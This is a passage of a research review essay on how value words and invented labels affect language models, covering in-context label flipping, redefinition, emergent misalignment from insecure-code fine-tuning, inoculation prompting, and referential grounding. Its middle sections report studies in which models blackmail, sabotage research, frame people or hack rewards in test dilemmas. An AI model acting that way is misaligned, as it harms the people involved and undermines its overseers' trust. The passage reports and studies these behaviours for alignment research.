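The experiments separated keys from values by copying activations between prompts that differed in one respect. Exchanging the two labels throughout a prompt reverses the right answer. In Qwen, copying only the values at the label tokens from the exchanged prompt, in nine of the upper layers, reproduced 86% of the effect. Another test kept the labels but replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other kind, and this time the effect came through the keys. In the eight heads that matched most sharply, the new keys lowered the margin by 0.55, while the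 new values raised it slightly. Replacing a sentence with another of the same kind made almost no difference, so only the sentence's kind affects the answer.

Several groups of heads do the work:

- About twenty writers, in the middle layers, copy each sentence's kind into the label that follows it.
- About ninety readers, in the upper layers, match the new sentence against the slots and copy out the labels. Disabling twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74, while disabling twenty random heads from the same layers had no effect. No head contributes more than 0.2 to the answer directly, which is why the model needs so many.
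- About two dozen brakes lower the probability of the label that occurred most recently. The readers favour recent slots, and the brakes correct for this. Without them the margin nearly tripled, but the model then tended to give whichever label came last.

The mechanism also has a gate that controls when the readers attend to the slots. A reader's shares of attention must add up to 1, so when it has nothing to look up, it attends to the first position in the prompt. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether any label has occurred more than once. If one has, a signal at the end of the prompt shifts the readers' attention from the first position towards the slots. Adding this signal artificially to prompts without a repeated label cut one reader's share of attention on the first position from 91% to 37%.

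Because of the gate, it matters how often each label appears. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time after one example of each label, 60 to 80% after two, and 96% after six. A list that used "tove" and "blick" once each might therefore have little effect on such a model, although a sentence that defines the words would be a different task. Gao and Gao also trained very small transformers on a similar task, and a gate developed only when the training penalized looking up labels that had not recurred. This suggests that pretrained models have a gate because most text contains no useful list of examples to look up.

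SmolLM3 and Llama have the same parts as Qwen, but different attention heads fill the roles, and the parts vary in strength. Llama's gate is much weaker, and the link between the repeat detectors and the final answer is clear only in Qwen.

The lookup also seems limited to attaching labels to distinctions that the model already makes. After twelve examples, the models still could not label words by features such as their third letter, and Gao and Gao found no simple trace of these features in the activations. When they inserted the missing category by hand, accuracy on one of these tasks rose from 50% to 71%. A model that can tell good reviews from bad can learn to call the good ones "foo", but if this limit extends to ethics, examples would not teach it a moral distinction that it lacks.

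### Separating the examples from the word

To test labels that have meanings of their own, Gao and Gao wrote prompts about four distinctions: animals and food, English and Spanish, questions and statements, and good and bad experiences. Each prompt had twelve examples and came in several versions, including one with natural labels and one with the same labels flipped. In every version, they counted the answer that fit the examples as correct.

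They then divided the margin into two parts. R is the part that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the label words. With natural labels the two favour the same answer, and with flipped labels they favour opposite ones:

natural margin = R + P

flipped margin = R − P

In Qwen3-4B, the average margin was 5.40 with natural labels, which makes the right label over 200 times as likely as the other, and 0.35 with flipped labels, which makes it only 1.4 times as likely. Adding the two equations gives 2R, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2P. So R is (5.40 + 0.35)/2, or about 2.87, and P is (5.40 − 0.35)/2, or about 2.52. The model does use the flipped examples, and their effect (R) is slightly larger than the opposing effect of the words' usual meaning (P).

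The arithmetic assumes that the examples contribute equally in both versions, which might not be true. Suppose the model relied less on examples that looked mistaken, so the examples contributed 3.5 with natural labels and 2.5 with flipped ones. Half of that difference, 0.5, would then count towards P, although it doesn't reflect how strongly the word's meaning favours an answer.

Interventions give some independent support for the split. Disabling most of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and are not part of the lookup, lowered the margin by 3.8 with natural labels but only by 1.1 with invented ones. This suggests that the influence of word meaning comes mostly from outside the lookup. The evidence about R is more mixed. The heads that Gao and Gao had identified using invented labels preserved only a quarter to a half of R when the labels were real words. They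 searched again and enlarged Qwen's set from 79 heads to 189, which preserved nearly all of R, while a random set of the same size preserved none.

### From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

Gao and Gao repeated the measurements on four sizes of Qwen3 base model:

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
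| R (follows the examples) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P (follows word meaning) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Margin with "foo" and "bar" | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |

Wei and colleagues were right to suspect that larger models have stronger associations, since P more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but R almost quadruples. The two cancel out in the smallest model, and in the largest, the label that matches the flipped examples is nearly three times as likely as the other. Models of every size have readers, brakes and a working gate, so larger models don't need a new component to follow flipped labels.

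Gao and Gao give part of the credit to heads that hold back the influence of word meaning. The combined effect of these heads rises with every step in model size, but so does that of the readers, and four models are too few to tell which matters more. Parameter count is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Qwen3-8B leans towards flipped labels, while the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters did no better than break even, though on different tasks.

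R is also larger than the margin with "foo" and "bar" at every size, so the examples have more influence when the labels are real words, even though R excludes the help from the words' meanings. Gao and Gao's explanation is that many more heads can copy a word like "animal" than can copy an arbitrary string. A familiar word is therefore easier to use in whatever role the prompt assigns it, though its meaning can make that role harder to follow.

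In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, R was 7.30 and P was 6.75. Both were over two and a half times as large as in the base model, but the balance between them hardly changed. The flipped margin was 0.55, slightly above the base model's 0.35. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that tuning made PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels. The effect may depend on the kind of tuning, and tuning methods have changed a great deal since 2023.

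All these figures are averages over the four distinctions, only one of which concerns good and bad. The averages can't show whether making a model call a bad experience "good" is easier or harder than making it call animals "food".

### A score that could only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025) went further in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concluding from eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters that a few examples cannot change what label words mean to models of this size. The main evidence was that every model had a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero on every task.

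The override rate is the share of answers that match both the true label and the label that the flipped examples call for. For a good review, the true label is "POS" and the flipped examples call for "NEG", so no answer can match both. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because the flipped examples changed every label to a different one. Even a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would have an override rate of zero. The zero rate therefore follows from the definition and is no evidence about the models.

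How often the answers agreed with the flipped examples is more informative. After eight examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B agreed with them 52.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 51.6% on another. The eight models ranged from about 18% to 63% on these two sets. Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so a figure near 52% is not evidence that a model has adopted the flipped meanings. It isn't evidence of a fixed anchor either, since the same model gave the true label over 90% of the time without examples. Agreement on the first set was only 13% after one example and was still rising when the experiment stopped at eight, whereas Wei and colleagues had used sixteen per label.

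The design also makes agreement harder because each prompt began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as "POS" or "NEG". A model that answers "POS" for a good review is following this instruction, so the flipped examples had to outweigh both the instruction and the stored meaning of the labels. Instruction tuning may strengthen the effect of the instruction. Consistent with this, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the flipped examples more often than the tuned version on four of the five two-label tasks.

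*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) found that even smaller models could learn flipped labels. The researchers tested seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, some of them not transformers, on tasks that included sentiment and hate speech. They consistently replaced each correct label with an incorrect one and scored the models against the replacements. All seven did better with flipped examples than with no examples, and most improved as the number of examples grew.

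The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Without examples, a model usually gives the true label, which counts as wrong under the flipped scoring. Its score therefore starts low and can rise a good deal even if the model still follows the flipped labels less than half the time. If agreement with the flipped labels rose from 10% to 45%, Wang and colleagues would say the model had learned them, and Krishna Kumar would say it had failed to adopt them. Both results fit Gao and Gao's finding that in small models the examples and the word's meaning have roughly equal influence.

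### Reversed answers and reversed meanings

Suppose a model does label every bad review "positive". The word might now mean negative to the model, at least within this prompt. But the model would give the same labels if it had inferred that whoever labelled the reviews likes what the reviewers complained about, such as burnt pasta, or that the task is to give wrong answers on purpose.

Counting labels, as these studies do, cannot show whether "positive" and "negative" have exchanged meanings for the model or it is only reversing its labels for reviews. Asking it in the same prompt to describe a cheerful guest's attitude in one word could distinguish the two. The model should answer "negative" if the words have exchanged meanings, but would probably still answer "positive" if it is only reversing review labels.

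Gao and Gao's measurements rule out a complete change of meaning in the models they studied. If the examples had fully exchanged the meanings of the two labels, the flipped margin would have been as large as the natural one, and P would have been 0. Instead, P was about as large as R in the smaller models and nearly three quarters as large in the 8B one. The lookup works without a change of meaning, because it copies "positive" from a slot the same way it copies "foo", much as the tags that bind a key to a box work whatever the box contains. So a model can use a value word in its new role while the word's old meaning still favours the opposite answer.

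### Stating the new meaning

A prompt can also redefine a word explicitly. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Inverse Scaling*. One item redefines π as 462 and then asks for its first digit, so the right answer is 4. Larger models at the time tended to do worse, the reverse of the pattern that Wei and colleagues had found with examples. In over half of the model families, the largest model did no better than chance.

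Some current models follow redefinitions much more reliably than earlier ones. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave 1,244 items from the same test to three recent models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, its GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinition, the two OpenAI models gave the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they had retained it even though they could follow a different one when asked. Results from models with a few billion parameters are therefore a poor guide to how the best current models handle an explicit definition.

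The main danger for strong models may be that they cannot see the definition. Wu and Xiao wrote questions about a fictional trading desk and a fictional restaurant group whose staff use some words in special ways, and withheld the definitions. GPT-6 Astra answered 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words incorrectly, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words with their usual meaning. A familiar word gives no sign that its meaning has changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which made more mistakes, often repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts, and its stated confidence did not indicate which of its answers about redefined words were wrong. Giving it the original definition raised its overall accuracy from 70% to 97%, but asking it to write its own definition first barely helped.

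This could easily happen with value words. A company might define "harm" narrowly on the first page of a long policy, then use software that shows the model only the passages that seem relevant to a question. In Wu and Xiao's tests on commercial contracts, such software included the relevant definition only 29 to 44% of the time. A model that didn't see the definition would probably apply the ordinary meaning of "harm" without any sign of doubt.

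A prompt can override even a definition that the model has read. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 870 pairs made from 30 nouns, verbs and adjectives. In their main example, they told the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then asked it for the last word of a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. Across all pairs, such redefinitions raised the probability of the newly assigned word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%.

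Adding an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs between the redefinition and the question was enough to make "mouse" the more likely answer again. A sentence that used "mouse" where one would expect "letter", which implies the opposite redefinition, also reversed the result. Without a redefinition, such sentences had almost no effect. The model seems to have treated the redefinition as evidence about how the prompt uses words, which later sentences could outweigh. If other models behave like this one, a value word would be especially hard to keep redefined, because phrases like "a good idea" and "good luck" appear in almost any long text. A stronger model might follow the redefinition more consistently.

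The figures in both studies are averages over many words, and moral words could behave differently, partly because their meanings depend so much on one another. Redefining π affects little besides calculations with π. But if a prompt states only that "good" means bad and "bad" means good, it is unclear whether "better", "praise" and "ought" change as well. Claims such as "Good acts deserve praise" become false if those words keep their usual meanings. Changing them too produces a full polarity swap, which is harder to notice.

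A stated reversal also depends on the meanings it reverses. The sentence "In this text, 'good' means bad" is informative only to a reader who already knows what "bad" means. It moves a stored meaning from one word to another without creating a new one. A prompt that redefined every value word would still have to refer to what the words normally mean.

A test on moral words could reverse the meaning of "good" and then present the model with a lost purse. A model that follows the new definition should say that returning the purse is not good. If told to do the good thing, it should keep the purse, unless it recognises that this now means doing wrong and refuses. If the request contains no value word, it should do whatever it would have done without the reversal, since the prompt has changed only the vocabulary. If this choice also changed, the reversal would have affected the model's conduct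 and not just its use of words.

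## Does the role an act is given in training change what a model does elsewhere?

A prompt that redefines "good" affects a model only while the prompt is in its context. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can have more lasting effects because it changes the model's weights. A model generalises when what it learned from those examples also affects how it handles very different inputs. Researchers can therefore train two copies of a model on the same answers, describe those answers differently in the surrounding text, and compare what the copies do in unrelated situations. A difference would mean that the description had affected the model's conduct, which is the kind of link Jackson and Pettit's output clauses assert for people.

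### Insecure code for a class

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer coding requests with code that contained security flaws. The models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers promoted anti-human views. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training answers contained secure code, or insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

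The teaching request gives the flawed code a different role. An assistant that slips a flaw into someone's program harms that person, but one that supplies the same code for a lesson is helping. The comparison therefore keeps the code fixed while changing the act itself, not just its label.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) later examined models trained on the teaching requests. These models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the explanation, but the habit had not spread to other topics. However, when a test prompt began with "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", a small share of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt. The trained models had apparently learned some of the wider misbehaviour, but they showed it only in a setting that resembled their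 training.

### Calling the assistant evil

Tan and colleagues also tested a description that does not excuse the act. In a method they call inoculation prompting, they put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for testing. Their main experiments trained GPT-4.1 on three sets of answers: insecure code, answers that exploit the way a task is scored (reward hacking), and statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three sets caused emergent misalignment when the sentence was left out of training. Including it almost eliminated the misalignment, although the models still wrote insecure code and professed unpopular tastes. The method also worked on GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

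An innocent description and a damning one both stopped the behaviour from spreading, so approval can't be the explanation. If a model learned to do whatever its training text approved of, calling the assistant evil should have made the spread worse. Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt works by making the behaviour less surprising. Training changes the weights more when the model assigns the target text a low probability. An evil assistant is likely to write harmful code, so the model can fit the examples without changing how it behaves as an ordinary assistant.

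A simpler experiment with Qwen2.5-7B shows this more clearly. All the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and a copy trained without inoculation learned both habits. When the training prompt included an instruction to answer in Spanish, 75% of the model's later answers were in English capitals, a combination that never appeared in the training answers. When the instruction was to use capitals, 96% of the later answers were in Spanish with normal capitalization. In each case the model mostly learned the habit that the instruction did not cover. The results depended somewhat on the wording of the test prompt, and the 75% fell to 35% without an added request to be concise.

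The meaning of the inoculation prompt matters too. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues compared four prompts:

| Prompt in training | Reduced emergent misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Calls the assistant malicious and evil | yes |
| Says that its code often has subtle errors | yes |
| Says that it writes code, without mentioning errors | no |
| A meaningless string of symbols | no |

The third prompt closely resembles the second in form, so the protection does not come merely from extra text in training that the test lacks.

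### Stronger requests, better protection

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same idea in *Inoculation Prompting* and adopted the same name for it. They fine-tuned small open models on data that taught a useful skill together with a bad habit, and added an instruction that asked for the habit. In all four settings, the inoculated models showed less of the habit when tested without the instruction and mostly kept the skill. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse.

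If inoculation works by making a behaviour expected, then instructions that elicit more of the behaviour before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues measured elicitation and protection for each instruction they tried and calculated the correlation between them.

| Bad habit | Model | Instruction in training (paraphrased) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | Make the code fail on all other inputs | 0.57 |
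| Rating reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | Reviews about ambiance are more positive | 0.90 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | 0.57 |
| Insulting replies | Qwen 2 7B | Write a very mean reply | 0.69 |

These correlations support the explanation, but there are exceptions. Showing an example of the coding habit was one of the best ways to inoculate against it, even though the example did not make Mixtral produce any such code before training. With Gemma, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" removed much of the protection. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that its prompts often failed to elicit the behaviour they named, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests.

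Both 2025 studies fine-tuned models on fixed answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied inoculation to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training rewards the ones that score well. They found that describing reward hacking as acceptable reduced the other misbehaviour that a model picked up while learning to hack. The description excuses the act, as the teaching requests did. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking itself.

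### Topic and polarity

The description of an act evidently matters, but it is less clear that models respond to whether the description is favourable. Tan and colleagues tested this almost by accident. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers, then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10% before training. Adding a prompt about loving owls during training prevented this change, as did a prompt about hating owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The prompt apparently had to mention owls but did not have to express the right attitude towards them.

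Inoculated models sometimes ignore polarity in cases more ordinary than a preference for owls hidden in lists of numbers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave harmless system prompts to a GPT-4.1 model that had been inoculated while learning to write insecure code, and some of the prompts brought back misaligned answers. Africa and Holmes, describing the same work, add that a sentence built like the inoculation prompt can bring the misalignment back even if it means the opposite.

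This weakens inoculation as evidence about value words. A model could learn "misbehave when the prompt discusses my character in this way" without representing the prompt as a criticism. Stored associations could produce that result, since opposites such as "secure" and "insecure" occur in similar contexts and have similar vectors. The experiments show that words on the right topic can confine a behaviour. To show that it matters whether those words are positive or negative, an experiment would have to swap good and bad in the training prompt and find a difference.

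### Names and tokens that start without a meaning

Two experiments come closer to using an invented word. In the first, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers only and asked it questions with the prompt "You are Bob".

| Prompt in the further training | Bob's language afterwards |
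|---|---|
| You are a helpful assistant | German |
| You always speak German | Spanish |
| You are Alice | Spanish |
| You are Alice, without the first round of training | German |

"You are Alice" protected Bob's Spanish as well as an explicit mention of German did. But the model first had to learn from training examples that Alice speaks German, so the name's role was already in the weights before the name could affect further learning. In a second version of the experiment, where Alice wrote in capitals, her name gave weaker protection than an explicit instruction.

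Africa and Holmes added a new token to the model's vocabulary. They wanted a label that users could not type, because anyone who types an English inoculation prompt can bring the bad behaviour back. They used about a thousand pairs of answers, each with one reckless and one careful answer to the same request, and trained only the token's vectors on questions such as whether an answer contained what the token named. They then fine-tuned the model on a mix of reckless advice, with the token as the whole system prompt, and careful answers without the token. Finally, they tested the model without the token.

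The table shows averages for advice on extreme sports and personal finance, from three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The first column of figures shows how dangerous the models' advice is, on a scale from 0 to 1, when nobody asks for bad advice. The second shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions when a user types the English label or something close to it.

| Label in fine-tuning | Danger of ordinary advice | Misaligned answers after typing the English label |
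|---|---|---|
| English sentence | 0.126 | 17.9% |
| New token, not trained on the pairs | 0.152 | 2.0% |
| New token, trained on the pairs | 0.129 | 1.8% |

Training the token on the pairs made ordinary advice slightly safer, but the improvement was clear in only three of the six combinations of model and topic. Even the untrained token, which began as a copy of the vectors for the word "thing", did nearly as well as the English sentence. The careful answers probably explain why this token worked when the meaningless string in Tan and colleagues' experiment failed. Only the reckless answers had the token, so the model could learn to associate the token with them during fine-tuning. In Tan and colleagues' test, every example had the string, so only a prompt that already meant something could help.

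The result shows that a label can acquire a role from scratch and that this role can affect behaviour, since restoring the token brought the reckless behaviour back. But the token got its role from fine-tuning that linked it directly to examples of reckless advice, not from other invented words. A model reading a single prompt has no such training to rely on, because its weights stay fixed. The method also failed on two other tasks, which concerned flattery and harassment.

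### Right acts and good reasons

Inoculation limits what a model learns from bad examples, and Anthropic has also studied what Claude learns from good ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested experimental versions of Claude in fictional dilemmas where the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. A version of Claude Sonnet 4 took actions like these 22% of the time.

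They first tried to fix this by training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. For a second set, they prompted the assistant to consider its ethical obligations when answering such dilemmas, then removed those prompts before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the second it more often explained why. In a third set, the users faced the dilemma instead of the assistant, which only advised them.

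| Training data | Misaligned conduct in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good conduct with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without a final revision of the answers | 19% |

The second and third rows come close to keeping the act fixed and changing only the text around it, although the answers may also have differed in general quality. The advice data provide better evidence that reasoning carries over to conduct, because in training Claude discussed what somebody else should do, while in the test it had to act, using tools such as email. The advice had very little effect without a final revision in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

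Training on the advice also improved behavior on a broader set of automated tests, where training on the similar dilemmas had not helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. These texts did not mention the test dilemmas, and they read like ordinary documents rather than conversations with an assistant. Training on them reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that text about values can change what a model does. But the documents used familiar value words, and the stories described what good characters think and do, so the reduction can't be attributed to the value words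 alone.

Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Like "Alice", the name "Claude" had acquired a role in training, and that role affected the model's behavior. But the connection between the name and the model was incomplete. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

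These results come from a company testing its own models, mostly on three kinds of fictional dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the models may still act harmfully in other situations, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encourages this.

### Why some lessons spread

Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026 for the Anthropic team that studies Claude's inner workings. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, for example, 10,000 demonstrations of good conduct barely improved the model's behaviour in very similar dilemmas. Their later successes show that poor generalisation can be avoided, but not that it has become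 rare.

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour widely, while training on a narrow set of good ones often changes it little. Tan and colleagues' idea about surprise may explain part of this difference. A helpful assistant is not expected to write insecure code, so a model trained on such code has to change its picture of the assistant, its usual behaviour in the prompt, or both. An assistant that declines to blackmail someone is behaving as helpful assistants normally do, so a model can learn that example with little change. Consistent with this explanation, Kutasov and colleagues found that putting a prompt that called for ruthlessness before well-behaved answers during training reduced later misbehaviour by more, presumably because the prompt made good conduct unexpected.

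The most likely explanation for why reasons help is that they apply to more cases than acts do. Surprise does not explain it. A model that learns only to leave one threatening email unsent has learned little about falsifying records. But if it learns that the email would be coercive and dishonest, the stored meanings of those two words connect the lesson to many other acts. The familiar value words would then be essential to the result, because an invented word without such connections could not extend the lesson beyond the passage that introduced it.

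### A test with invented words

Apart from the meaningless string and the new tokens, every description in these experiments used words the models already understood. The experiments therefore show that a description can redirect a model's existing values and habits. None of them tested whether a role made only of invented words could create a value.

One could test it by repeating the insecure code experiment with passages like the two about tove and blick. Every training answer would contain the same flawed code as before, and only the text in front of it would vary:

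- Familiar anchors: "People praise tove code and punish blick code. You write blick code."
- Invented words only: "People dran tove code and sporl blick code. You write blick code."
- A passage of similar length about something else.

Each training example would need newly invented words, so that no single invented word could build up a meaning in the weights as Africa and Holmes's token did. The order of the two halves of the first sentence should also vary. After training, the experimenter would remove the passages and count the model's misaligned answers to general questions.

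Both excuses and accusations can stop bad behaviour from spreading, so fewer misaligned answers alone would not show that the model had understood "blick" as a criticism. Each passage would therefore need a second version that ends "You write tove code". With the familiar anchors, flawed code is more surprising from an assistant that writes praiseworthy code than from one whose code people punish. If the model works out which invented word is praise and which is criticism, the "blick" version should do more to stop the bad behaviour from spreading.

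With only invented words, the two versions should give the same result apart from chance. Swapping "tove" with "blick" and "dran" with "sporl" turns one version into the other. Since the words are new each time and their order varies, the two sets of training data do not differ systematically. Both versions might still reduce misalignment, as the untrained token did in a different design, but the reduction would not depend on the model taking the code to be good or bad.

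A further experiment could look at guidance directly by training a model on thousands of examples, with new words each time, to choose the one option out of three that a passage calls "tove". The model might then do the same with passages and options it had never seen. Its choices would follow a role given in the prompt, but it would have learned to act on that role from the training examples, where the tove option was always the right answer. If the blick option were always the right answer instead, training on the same passages would produce the opposite disposition.

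## Does the right role settle what a value word refers to?

Suppose training produces a model that reasons with "good" as people do and acts on its judgements. The word then has much the same role for the model as for a person, but it could still refer to something else. When people use the word, it refers to goodness, if it refers to anything, but when the model uses it, it might refer to whatever pleases the people who rate its answers. The model and its users would then agree that returning a lost purse is good, but they might disagree about an act that nobody had rated.

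Two debates bear on whether a value word's role settles what it refers to. Researchers have argued since 2020 about whether models trained on text refer to anything. The other debate dates from the early 1990s, and in it moral philosophers disagree about whether two communities could give their moral words the same role and still refer to different properties.

### The octopus and the coconut

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks or sounds, and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the cable between two castaways and encounters only form. They argue that the octopus could not understand instructions for building a coconut catapult, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults.

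The argument makes a claim about meaning and also predicts that the octopus will eventually give itself away, for instance by failing to answer a question about the catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they restate the argument with an octopus that the castaways might never catch. Its messages would still seem to have no meaning of their own, because the castaways supply all the meaning when they read them.

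Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, but do not show, that meaning depends on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. They also understood "water" long before anyone knew its chemical composition, and learning the composition enriched a concept that already had meaning. On this view, reference is one optional part of a word's conceptual role, important for some words but not others.

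Piantadosi and Hill also argue that text can reveal roles it never states, because people's concepts produced the text, much as gravity produces the Moon's movements. Their example is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein shapes. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) similarly recasts the octopus as a statistician and argues that the statistics of text can encode "implicit grounding".

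"Justice" is one of Piantadosi and Hill's examples of a word with no discernible referent, so value words may seem the easiest case for their view. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, holds that using "justice" correctly requires only knowing how it relates to words like "fairness", "law" and "crime". But Borchmann draws on the linguist Witold Mańczak, who thought that a few words in any language must have meanings that people take as self-evident, like axioms in mathematics. So even on this view, relations to other words can't supply the meaning of every word.

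"Just" may also have a referent even though nobody can point at justice. A judge who calls a verdict just can be wrong, and something has to make the judge wrong. The word's role may be enough to settle what it refers to if the mistake is only a conflict with other things people say about justice, but if a fact about the verdict makes the judge wrong, the word has to be connected with facts of that kind.

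### What it would take to refer

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the missing connection referential grounding, which is whatever makes a word or an internal state refer to a particular thing in the world. They argue that relations among words can't provide it, because indefinitely many networks of words are coherent and something else has to select one that fits our world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a study in which GPT-3 was given the numerical codes for a few colour words and asked for the codes of others. It did well, which suggests that it had already learned from text roughly how colours are arranged. But they do not count a matching arrangement as reference, because one can match almost any structure to some set of objects, as Putnam's relabelling argument also shows.

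Cameras and microphones would not be enough either. In one thought experiment, an implant records everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the recordings. The network would connect words with sights and movements, but only by connecting some representations with others, which would not explain what makes any of them about the world.

Drawing on theories of mental representation, they propose two conditions for reference. First, information about the thing must reach the system through a causal chain, as smoke carries information about fire. The chain can include other people's testimony, as it does for most people who talk about enriched uranium, and a language model could be another link in it.

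Second, the system's history must give its internal states the function of carrying that information, so that they can be wrong. Next-token prediction sets a standard only about words. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training favours the kinds they prefer, can add a standard about the world when the raters look for truthfulness. A false statement about uranium would then fail by the model's own standard. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that examples in a prompt could set such a standard for as long as the prompt lasts.

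The second condition is harder to apply to value words. Raters also rank answers by how harmless they are, but it is unclear whether this gives a model the function of avoiding harm or of avoiding what raters disapprove of. The same doubt arises about uranium, since training rewards an answer that a rater mistakenly believes, but other people can check that belief with instruments. When people dispute a judgement about harm, they often have only further judgements to consult.

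Value words also guide action as well as describe. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a robot system in which a language model breaks down a request like "bring me an apple" into steps. They note that a statement succeeds when it matches the world, while a goal succeeds when someone changes the world to match it. They leave open whether achieving goals could help ground a model's words. "Returning the purse is good" looks like a statement but is also supposed to lead someone to return the purse, so an account of how "uranium" refers may explain only part of what "good" does.

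Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding could solve the problem, but argues that it remains unsolved.

### Borrowing reference from people

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. In their framework, a person can learn about the world either from experience or from what others have written. A model cannot learn from experience, so it depends on text written by people who had already connected their words with the world. On this account, a model's apparent competence with meaning derives from human experience.

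Rhee views the same dependence more favorably. He discusses Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that a model's inputs are not bare strings, because people have a history of using those strings to refer. He also discusses Koch, who argues that a model can inherit the reference of a name, as a student inherits "Napoleon" from a teacher. Rhee accepts this but thinks it leaves out how the inherited connection guides the model's calculations. He answers that training turns the patterns of human use into stable relations among numbers. Rhee agrees with Floridi and colleagues that people are the source of the connection, so their dispute is partly about whether borrowed reference counts as reference.

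Borrowing seems a promising account of "good". A model that learned the word from centuries of human use might refer to whatever people refer to with it, even where its own judgement is poor. "Tove" has no such history, but a prompt's author could supply a short one. Suppose someone coins "tove" for generous acts and "blick" for stingy ones, then writes the wholly invented passage. A model that repeats "tove" might refer to generosity, just as someone who overhears a name can ask about its bearer. If the author had swapped the two meanings, "tove" would have referred to stinginess in the same passage, but the model's calculations would have been identical. Inherited reference could therefore settle what the word stands for without helping the model apply it.

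Different people in different situations can write the same prompt, and for each of them there is a set of conclusions that a well-informed person could draw. The mathematics in Floridi and colleagues' paper suggests that a careful model should assert only the conclusions that belong to all of these sets, so that its answer is safe whoever wrote the prompt. For the invented passage, these would include the claim that no act is both tove and blick, but not the claim that tove acts are generous.

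### Three kinds of inferentialism

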